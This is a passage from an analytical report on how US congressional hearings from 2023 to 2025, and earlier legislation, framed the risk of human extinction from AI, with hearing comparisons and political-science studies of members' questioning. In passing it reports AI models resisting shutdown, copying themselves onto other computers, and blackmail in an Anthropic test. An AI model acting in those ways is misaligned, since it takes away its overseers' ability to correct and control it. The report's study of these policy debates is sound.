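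Sherman raised the subject again on the House floor in April 2023, shortly before Senate hearings gave it a much larger audience. In *Issues of the Day*, Sherman (2023) complained that the country had "squandered at least 23 years" and proposed spending 10 percent of AI research money on preventing and monitoring for self-awareness and ambition. But he also said the issue would not affect anyone until the second half of the century. Since his first speeches, he had been asking colleagues to act early against something that might happen long after they left office. A member facing reelection every two years could agree with everything he said and still reasonably delay acting on it.

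For most of this period, the warning also depended heavily on him. He raised it in speeches, in other people's hearings and in a hearing of his own, but none of these gave Congress a regular occasion to return to it. Colleagues who responded usually turned to the part their committee already handled, such as nanoparticles or genetics.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

The 2022 statute that defines existential risk began as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Its sponsors, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, led the Senate's homeland security committee. Congress passed the bill as part of that year's very large defense authorization act, so members could vote for the measure without debating it separately.

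The Act directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They must collect expert estimates of how likely the threats are and how bad the consequences would be. They must also plan how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

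The 2022 Act covers AI only under "emerging technologies", so people could support better disaster planning without accepting a prediction about superintelligence. This probably made the law easier to pass. The 2003 nanotechnology law was more explicit about AI that surpasses people, but it required much less analysis of the danger. The 2022 Act requires officials to estimate the risk of human extinction, but they report only every ten years, so Congress has few occasions to discuss the results.

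## Hearings from 2023 to 2025 compared: how the danger was framed

Members of Congress can treat AI as a danger to safety, a threat to jobs, a contest with China or several other kinds of problem. Political scientists call this choice framing. The chair first frames a hearing through its title and invitations, and the leading members do so again in their opening statements. Witnesses can then accept the frame or try to widen it. The seven hearings below drew on some of the same companies and people but differed greatly in how much room they left for discussing extinction.

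| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| July 25, 2023 | Same | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
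| September 12, 2023 | Same | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| September 17, 2024 | Same | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Smith |
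| June 25, 2025 | House select committee on China | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall, Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
| September 17, 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Shaping Tomorrow | Kinsey Fabrizio, Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee |

None of the hearing titles names a danger from AI itself. The first three are about making law, and two of the three from 2025 are about winning or leading. Between the two periods, the Senate went from Democratic to Republican control and the presidency also changed hands, so comparing the periods can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of who was in charge.

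### Two Senate hearings ten weeks apart

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, opened the May 2023 hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then listed harms AI was already causing, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work.

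He also said that Congress had waited too long to deal with social media and must not do the same with AI. Other senators and Marcus drew the same lesson. It gave them a reason to act before the worst harm arrived, as people worried about extinction would also want. But the comparison raised different harms, mainly to children and privacy, and different legal goals. The first AI bill Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced together, for example, would have denied AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms.

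Hawley, the ranking member, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb". He said the press had spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, while the consequences of the bomb still haunted the world. He used the comparison to ask how AI could serve the liberty of the American people instead of "the power of the few", though a listener could easily take the bomb as a symbol of human extinction. Near the end he asked whether the country could balance innovation with its moral responsibility to humanity and to freedom.

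Altman took up the more hopeful half of the comparison, saying that AI could be "a printing press moment". Gizmodo's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press* reported that Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, also used the atom bomb comparison, even though all three witnesses played down doomsday scenarios. None of the witnesses mentioned extinction in their spoken statements. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, was the most alarmed. He compared current systems to bulls in a china shop, but his examples were election lies, bad medical advice and a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a suicide. When Blumenthal later quoted an earlier statement of Altman's about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, he suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

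The witnesses disagreed about whether to regulate AI models themselves or only their uses, which matters a great deal for existential risk. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, called AI "just a tool" and wanted rules for particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Such rules can govern software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but they do much less to address a model that is dangerous in itself, perhaps before any customer has used it. A license based on capability could at least apply to such a model.

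The subcommittee also printed documents from outside groups, including a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter had asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The memorandum appears on page 1,459 of the printed volume, after another group's report of more than 1,200 pages.

By July 25 Blumenthal was using much stronger language. At that session, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary" about AI. He said he could tell them about cures for disease, but their attention stayed on the "science fiction image" of an intelligent device out of control and copying itself. He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears, and he named "potentially even human extinction" among the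 dangers they described.

Brad Sherman had said in 2008 that no one at a town hall ever asked whether Congress was spending enough time on machines smarter than people. Blumenthal now presented the subject as one that voters brought to him. He proposed a new agency that would write rules and also fund research into defenses against AI that escaped control, such as a system that resisted being switched off. He added that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and again called job loss one of the worst nightmares.

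The other two senators who made opening statements raised different concerns from Blumenthal's. Hawley said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He was assuming that AI would do what its owners wanted, whereas Blumenthal was describing machines that obeyed nobody. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she was particularly interested in elections.

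The witnesses categorized the danger differently. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sorted risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present, the misuse of AI for science and engineering came next, and the long-term risk was that autonomous models might threaten humanity. His spoken statement focused on the second category. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they could supply all of them within two to three years. That risk is catastrophic rather than existential, and Amodei left the existential risk almost entirely out of his spoken statement, though he included it in his written testimony.

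Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, talked about losing control of superhuman systems. He said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it might come within years or decades. He asked for licenses, far more safety research and, because no regulation would be perfect, work on countermeasures against "rogue AIs".

Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, cited computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control once they surpassed human abilities. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. He explained the problem with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Engineers may give an AI system a goal that leaves out something people care about, and the system will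 then pursue that goal at their expense. With language models, he added, nobody even knows what the goals are. His written testimony, posted in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), opens with the question of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about AI and extinction, set out to collect a handful of relevant quotations from the hearing and ended up with a long post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*. The post calls the amount of attention to the subject surprising. Still, the hearing was not dedicated to existential risk, because its title and stated goal concerned legislation. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election, and Hawley's was about Google's stake in Anthropic.

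Attendance also fell, from 13 senators in May to five in July, according to the record. Blumenthal mentioned that many members were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing. Far fewer senators therefore heard the warning of human extinction in person than had heard the discussion of jobs and deepfakes.

### From hearings to a closed forum and a roadmap

The third hearing, on September 12, 2023, was about what to put into law. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said in his opening statement (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He described all three hearings as steps toward legislation. The week before, he and Hawley had announced a framework under which a federal agency would license advanced AI models and audit the companies that made them.

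The hearing took place a day before the first of Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young ran and moderated nine of these closed sessions that autumn. More than 150 experts took part.

The eighth forum, held on December 6 and titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", came closer to a session on extinction than any hearing in the table. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system's goals match those of its designers. A public committee hearing with the forum's title would very likely have counted as a dedicated hearing.

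At least one participant objected to the word "doomsday" and to the thinking behind it. Hodan Omaar was an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she did not dispute that existential harm was conceivable, and she listed three ways extremely advanced AI might cause it. A system could do something its makers never intended, or a terrorist group could use it to design a pathogen. It could also upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by finding the weapons that one side relies on for retaliation.

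She opposed calling such a system "God-like AI". People had accused genetic engineers of playing God, she wrote, and had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It did not, and stopping the research would have been a mistake. The comparison is limited, because a black hole would have been an accidental by-product of the physicists' work, while several AI companies are trying to build AGI on purpose.

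Omaar also conceded that policymakers could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan what to do if somebody built it. She thought this more promising than an expert panel like the one on climate change, because AI safety research was so new that a panel might produce only a "brittle consensus". Her plan depends on people having time to respond after the institute raises the alarm, so someone who expects people to lose control of AI quickly would probably want restrictions before then.

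In May 2024 the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in a roadmap. It lists the December forum under a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", and gives no reason for the change. Its most prominent request is for Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year in funding for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible.

Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risk just once. The mention was a remark that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI might cause severe harm, while others were more optimistic. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, complained to Roll Call that the United States had still done nothing to restrict actions that could lead to existential consequences. An IBM executive gave the opposing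 view, recalling that Montgomery had told one of Schumer's sessions that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing regime.

Roll Call's count is low, but it gives the right general impression. The roadmap's introduction says that AI raises "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". In the national security chapter, the senators ask committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and develop a policy to match. The policy chapters never use the words "existential" or "extinction".

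A word count also misses the senators' position on the question that had divided Altman and Montgomery. They wrote that participants had proposed everything from limits on computing power to rules for particular uses. The senators encouraged committees to consider a system based on what AI models can do, covering both immediate and long-term risks, and encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. The roadmap is therefore weak evidence that the senators had dismissed the danger, but it suggests they expected arguments other than extinction to persuade their colleagues.

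The Judiciary subcommittee returned to the subject on September 17, 2024, with the hearing on insiders' perspectives. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Mitchell at Google. Blumenthal introduced the panel as experts "of conscience and conviction about the promise and the dangers" of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The July 2023 witnesses had drawn their authority mostly from scientific standing or from running a company, whereas the title of the 2024 hearing drew attention to the fact that several witnesses had worked inside the companies and left.

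### What one researcher found in all six Judiciary hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the whole series of "Oversight of AI" hearings, including two sessions not in the table, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. It draws on about 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses.

She began by listing each witness's affiliation and the interest that person represented. She then carried out a thematic analysis, reading closely, labeling passages and grouping the labels into recurring ideas. The passages were one to six lines long, mostly about three. While labeling them, she wrote memos only about which understandings of AI came up as shared ones. She drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's idea that broad beliefs about technology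 affect how governments treat a new invention. Winner is the political scientist who told the House Science Committee in 2003 that he hoped machines would never surpass people.

Leach found three shared understandings. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer but could not do so yet. Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach argues that senators repeated such hopes and often dropped the qualifications. She also thinks the promise of future benefits made present harms seem acceptable.

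The second is that AI is inevitable. Dally told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can send software around the world. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Leach calls the third understanding "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies' AI carries American values and must stay ahead of foreign rivals. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

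Existential risk is not on Leach's list, although the July 2023 record shows that the hearings gave it more than passing attention. Leach was looking for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators widely accepted. A few people at the hearings feared extinction and others ignored it, so it could be prominent in one hearing without becoming a shared understanding. Leach also reports no counts, so her study doesn't show how much time the hearings spent on any theme.

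Her findings still help explain why talk of extinction led to so little. A senator who believes that AI will cure cancer, that nobody can stop it and that China will build it anyway has three reasons not to slow it down, however frightening it may be. Blumenthal's July statement fits this well. In it he named extinction, and he also called AI's progress an "inexorable flow of development" that people could condemn or regret but that was real.

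Leach's critical view of AI probably affected what she noticed. She writes that AI models copy patterns and do not know or learn anything, and that companies exaggerate what their products will do. She is most concerned about present harms, such as pollution from data centers, discrimination and scams. Someone with these views is likely to treat a warning about superhuman AI as another exaggeration. She does quote Altman's fear of causing "significant harm to the world" and Blumenthal's view that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but she uses both to argue that neither man was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology.

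That goes too far, because Altman had asked for licensing and testing in May, and in July Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development. A license is a restriction, even if critics can reasonably call such proposals inadequate or self-serving. Leach also notes that Bengio and Russell, who both testified, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Their dissent from the idea of inevitability deserved more attention than a footnote. She quotes nothing from the insiders' hearing, where one might expect more such dissent.

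Leach's figures are also inconsistent. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses. Eight of them (38%) have "tech industry" as their only label. Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell have that label alongside another, which brings the total to 11. Adding Toner and Saunders, whom she describes as formerly of the industry, makes it 13 (62%). Only this widest definition comes close to her description of the participants as overwhelmingly from industry, and it includes several of the industry's best-known critics. Her quotations are stronger evidence than her numbers that companies shaped the discussion.

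### Winning as the subject: May 2025

Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the hearing of May 8, 2025 to examine how removing regulatory barriers could "secure U.S. dominance", according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). All four witnesses were company leaders, whereas each of the first three Judiciary hearings had included an academic or outside critic.

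At the Senate Commerce Committee's 2025 hearing *Winning the AI Race*, Cruz said that America "has to beat China" and must choose between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". He credited America's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s with much of its later growth, and criticized President Joe Biden's executive order for portraying AI as "dangerous and opaque". Cruz treated the government's fear as a mistake that Congress had to undo, whereas Blumenthal in 2023 had treated the public's fear as a reason to pass laws.

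Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking Democrat, disagreed with Cruz about standards, research funding and the bills that had stalled the year before, but she did not challenge the hearing's framing. She said she was "all for winning" and talked about chips, electricity and the need for more electricians. When the leaders of both parties accept the same purpose for a hearing, a witness who wants to raise a different problem gets no help from either.

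In his written statement, Altman predicted AGI during President Donald Trump's time in office, whereas his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Cruz's 2016 hearing that it was probably between 10 and 100 years away. Altman also wrote that the abilities that would make AGI useful would "create new risk areas" and that AGI had to be safe to reach its full potential. At the hearing, he announced that he would depart from his script. He talked about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis and called America's record of innovation "magic", but he did not mention safety. A researcher who had only the spoken statement would miss both the forecast and the mild warning.

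Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the session as a notable shift by industry leaders toward opposing regulation more forcefully. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who takes existential risk very seriously, counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. His account is a comic paraphrase and can't replace a proper count. It also includes a possible exception, Montana Republican Tim Sheehy's joke about Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

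A much less partisan summary, from the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, is consistent with Mowshowitz's view. *Senate Commerce Committee Hearing on the AI Race* lists export controls, energy, deepfakes, copyright and wireless connectivity among the subjects discussed, but not extinction or loss of control. Mowshowitz thought Altman was mostly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Mowshowitz also expected the mood in Congress to change again, perhaps rapidly.

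### Superintelligence at a hearing about China

Seven weeks later the House select committee on China met to discuss how America could outpace authoritarian governments. Its advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), referred to an "AI arms race". John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, said in his opening statement that the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its center. Up to this point the hearing resembled Cruz's.

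Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat and the ranking member, then gave an opening statement full of pictures and film clips. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), describes them. He began with a paralyzed woman whom AI had helped to speak again, then showed a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He also played a scene from *The Matrix* after these, which he described as the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had "broken loose from human control".

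He explained that this army was a form of AGI, and immediately added that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek to "surveil and suppress us". These are separate dangers, because no government controls the machines in the film, while an AI that spied on Americans for Beijing would be doing what its owners wanted. Joining them let Krishnamoorthi bring a story about human extinction into a hearing on China, but made it less clear what people should be afraid of. He separated them again when he described his planned AGI Safety Act and said that no AI should be released until it was known to be safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI".

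Beall made the connection more carefully. He had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told members that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial and military advantage. The second was toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He said leading scientists were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He also said that such systems, in the wrong hands and without guardrails, could destroy power grids or create incurable viruses.

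Beall's recommendations included nearly everything supporters of the first race could want: stricter protection of American technology, deregulation, and a military twice as lethal at half the cost. He also asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a "narrow dialogue" with China about how to reduce the danger, though he assured members that he was not suggesting befriending China. Someone who fears superintelligence could object that the first race speeds up the second, since both involve the same chips and companies. Beall did not resolve this tension, but separating the two races let him describe the second without asking anyone to give up on the first.

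Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, called winning the contest with China "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the country also had to get safety right. In his spoken statement, he raised the blackmail test of an Anthropic model that Scott Perry had cited on June 5. He stressed that the conditions were extreme and that models from every major AI company did similar things. He said Americans could manage such problems at home but not in China. Mahnken, a defense strategist, also accepted the contest but drew a different lesson. He warned that one of the two ways to lose was to "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook the United States.

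Members took an interest in what they had heard. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quoted or described seven of them, including Krishnamoorthi, on subjects such as loss of control and limits on military AI. It called the focus on beating China unsurprising but the discussion of safety substantive too. It acknowledged that this optimism might be wishful thinking, since Congress was considering a long ban on state AI regulation that same week.

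The House Oversight subcommittee's session that September had a much more open title, broad enough to include both Hammond's warning about losing control and an article about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs advanced algorithms. Eric Burlison submitted the article, according to the House Oversight Committee's index. But individuals had to raise the danger themselves, because the broad framing did not put it on the agenda.

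### Does competition with China crowd the danger out?

Leach and Mowshowitz both give reasons to think that framing AI as a race keeps existential risk out of hearings. Leach argues that AI nationalism closes off criticism by tying the technology to American ideals. Mowshowitz says that senators and executives used the race as an excuse to dismiss every other concern. The May 2025 hearing is good evidence for their view, but the race alone does not seem to be enough to exclude existential risk. Superintelligence took up much of the testimony at the June hearing, even though its title and chair put American leadership first.

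The race with China cannot by itself explain why the June hearing discussed losing control of AI, since the race was just as prominent in May. The hearings differed in other ways that could explain it. In June, Krishnamoorthi, who cared about AGI, gave one of the two opening statements. Two of the three witnesses wanted to talk about losing control, and Anthropic had published another alarming experiment the week before. The select committee's only subject is also China, so anyone who wants to discuss a different problem there has to connect it to China.

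The most important difference may be which policies members used the race to support. Cruz used it to argue for fewer rules, so a warning about dangerous AI would have undercut the purpose of his hearing. In June, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi used it to argue for keeping advanced chips away from China and Chinese AI out of the federal government. A warning about powerful AI strengthened their case, and many people who fear superintelligence also support chip controls.

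Amodei had explained why in July 2023. If the United States protected its supply of chips and kept its lead, he said, it would have "enough breathing room" to impose strict safety standards on its own companies. The argument works only if the United States then imposes those standards, and nothing in the race requires it to. In May 2025, Su, who runs the chip company AMD, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same race. She warned that if other countries could not buy American chips, they would adopt alternatives that would improve over time.

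Speakers have also raised extinction without tying it to China. In July 2023, Blumenthal raised it by citing his constituents' fears, and Bengio and Russell by discussing the history of their science. Blumenthal mentioned China only in passing in his opening statement, saying that Beijing apparently agreed that AI should not govern the use of nuclear weapons.

Competition with China can bring the danger of advanced AI to members' attention, but it tends to shift the discussion away from that danger. Members hear about loss of control partly as something that might happen in China, and the most readily available remedies are export controls and bans on Chinese software. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* presented the June hearing as being about how to balance safety against the need to dominate China. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat who had attended,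 recalled it when he opened another of the committee's hearings in 2026. According to the Office of Representative André Carson's *Transcript*, he learned from it that the stakes of the competition with China "could not be higher".

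## Exchanges between members and witnesses: what a single question can change

Members can use their five minutes with the witnesses however they like. Some ask for facts, while others make a speech or attack a witness in front of the cameras. Political scientists have measured these habits across thousands of hearings. They did not study existential risk specifically, but their results suggest why few members ask about it. Transcripts of individual hearings show what happened when a member did.

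### How researchers score members' questions

*When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park 2021) examines when members of Congress "grandstand," meaning that they use a hearing to send political messages to the public. Park collected more than a million statements that members made at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016.

She therefore paid 169 online workers who had passed a test to judge a sample of 3,000 paragraphs. They saw two paragraphs at a time and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Grandstanding meant praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question to embarrass a witness. Requests for facts or expert opinion counted as the opposite. Software learned from these choices and gave every statement a score from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs set aside as a check, its scores correlated at about 0.7 with the human ones, so they are better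 for comparing large groups of statements than for judging a single speech.

Park found that the same member grandstands more when in the minority. The member's grandstanding score was 0.6 points higher under divided government, and 1.3 points higher when the majority party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. These effects are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. Chairs' statements scored more than four points lower than those of ordinary members. Members scored 2 to 2.5 points higher on the most powerful committees, and on those dealing with foreign affairs or national security, than on other committees. Park's explanation is that members who have little chance of changing policy use their time to please an audience.

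By this reasoning, a member who worries about AI but cannot pass a law has a motive to make speeches about it. But the score can't separate a sincere warning from a performance. When Richard Blumenthal told witnesses in July 2023 that people feared human extinction, he was taking a position, and Park's workers might have called it grandstanding however strongly he believed it.

In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) separately measured how far a member presented or requested facts and how far the member tried to make a witness embarrassed, angry or uncomfortable. Ten people with experience as congressional staff compared 183 question periods from the two chambers' main oversight committees between 2007 and 2010.

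The staff thought that confrontational questioning was, if anything, slightly more informative than other questioning, but the correlation was only 0.14 and the true figure could be zero. Undergraduates who did the same task thought it was much less informative, with a correlation of −0.92. People watching a hearing may therefore assume that a hostile exchange contains little information when an experienced staff member would find plenty of facts in it.

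The most confrontational exchange in the sample was between Representative Henry Waxman and Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, after the 2007 financial crisis. Waxman read out Greenspan's past statements in favor of free markets and asked if his ideology had led him to decisions he regretted. When Greenspan began explaining something else, Waxman interrupted and returned to the question. In the AI hearings, members often quoted a witness's earlier words but then let the witness move away from the question.

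Eldes and colleagues also found that more members spoke at hearings with confrontational exchanges, about 0.7 more for each point on the confrontation scale. Hearings with more informative exchanges had about 0.5 fewer speakers, although that result is less certain. Members decide to attend before they hear any questions, so the researchers think the subject and choice of witnesses probably explain the pattern. This suggests that a technical session with little-known safety researchers would struggle to attract members.

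The study's scores can't show what a question gets an AI executive to say. The researchers wanted to study members, so they removed the witnesses' answers before anyone scored the questions. They also used only hearings with at least one government witness.

### A subject with few votes attached

Grandstanding may help members get reelected. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, compared the same House members' grandstanding scores and election results over time. When a member's score rose by ten points, their vote share in the next election tended to rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a correlation, and something else that changed between elections could explain it.

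The electoral reward also depended on public interest in the hearing, which Park measured by the number of members who spoke. Grandstanding was associated with a higher vote share in the hearings with the most speakers and a lower one in those with the fewest. Political action committees, which collect and donate money on behalf of organized interests, gave more to members who were effective at passing bills but no more to those who grandstanded.

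Brad Sherman's remark about town halls and the thin attendance in July 2023 suggest that existential risk has been a poor subject for winning votes. A member thinking mainly about the next election would usually do better to ask about jobs or children's safety. Ambition is therefore a weaker explanation when a member raises existential risk at a quiet hearing. It remains possible, because a clip can reach many people online and Park did not analyze questions about AI separately.

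Hearings about problems produce more grandstanding than hearings about solutions or how to carry them out, according to *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024). If AI hearings follow this pattern, a hearing on whether AI might kill everyone would have more speeches from members and leave witnesses less time to answer than a hearing on how to test AI models.

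### Altman's worst fear, May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal read OpenAI's Sam Altman a sentence Altman had written in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Altman could explain it, Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. He then asked Altman what his own biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

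Altman answered the part about jobs. He expected AI to affect employment significantly but thought better jobs would follow. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about jobs too. Gary Marcus also began with jobs, but then said he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear. He pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what that fear was, and said they ought to find out.

Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". This answer was much graver than his first, but he still did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal did not ask what kind of harm he meant. Josh Hawley, who spoke next, asked about AI models that could predict public opinion and how they might affect elections.

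Like Waxman, Blumenthal started with the witness's own words, but he then offered Altman a milder meaning for them. Another witness, Marcus, had to bring the discussion back. He could do so because he sat on the same panel and Blumenthal had asked him to comment. If all the witnesses had been company executives, the discussion might have ended with Altman's answer about jobs.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a reckless part of the AI community might use it to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. He then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day.

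Kennedy had told the witnesses to assume the danger, so they had no reason to debate how likely it was. Montgomery returned to rules for particular uses of AI. Marcus wanted a safety review before companies released a system widely, much as the government reviews drugs. Altman proposed an agency that could license powerful systems and "take that license away". He also wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers. That answer concerned loss of control and was more specific than anything he had said to Blumenthal.

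Kennedy followed up by asking if Altman was qualified to run the agency. Altman said he loved his current job, and Kennedy asked how much money he made. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next and moved on to harmful content, including a faked picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Other senators that day were also more interested in a new agency than in self-copying AI. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress needed to create one. Kennedy's hypothetical therefore prompted policy proposals that his colleagues could discuss without sharing his premise.

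### Openings at the May 2025 hearing

Altman testified before senators again on May 8, 2025, at Ted Cruz's hearing on winning the AI race, but no one quoted his 2015 sentence to him. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, came closest to raising existential risk when he asked Altman to address people's worries about the singularity. Altman replied that he was excited but also cautious, that AI tools would be capable of things people could not yet grasp, and that everyone should approach them with humility, but he did not say what might go wrong.

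Fetterman's question was so open that Altman could treat it as a question about the pace of change. Neither Marcus nor any other outside critic was on the panel to point out what Altman had left unsaid. A generous reader could still call the exchange substantive, since some people who worry about a singularity fear losing control.

Two other senators came close to the subject without asking about it. Amy Klobuchar quoted a newspaper columnist who could not tell whether AI was leading people to heaven or hell, then asked Altman if he agreed with regulating AI according to its risks. He did. She described harms from scams and misuse by people with bad intentions. After his joke about Skynet, Tim Sheehy asked the witnesses to name, in five words or fewer, what they needed from the government to win the race, and Brad Smith of Microsoft asked for more electricians.

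Members have asked about safety standards. When Maria Cantwell asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set standards for AI, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, he had asked for a licensing agency. Cantwell's question put his new position on the record, although her question was more about the speed of innovation than the danger of losing control.

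### Fourteen turns in June 2025

Seven weeks later, 14 members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken. Four members asked about AI acting against people's wishes. This is the order in which they spoke, according to the committee's transcript.

| Turn | Member | Main subjects | Asked about AI acting against people's wishes? |
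|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Krishnamoorthi (D) | Chinese AI, chips, an AI that let a person die | Yes |
| 2 | Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling, skilled immigrants | No |
| 3 | Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | No |
| 4 | LaHood (R) | The proposed ban on state AI laws | No |
| 5 | Dunn (R) | Blackmail by AI, hidden behavior | Yes |
| 6 | Moulton (D) | State laws, international limits on AI | No, but Beall raised superintelligence |
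| 7 | Johnson (R) | Data centers abroad, safety versus speed | No |
| 8 | Torres (D) | Chips, energy, the race to superintelligence | No |
| 9 | Hinson (R) | Allies, Anthropic's political ties, espionage | No |
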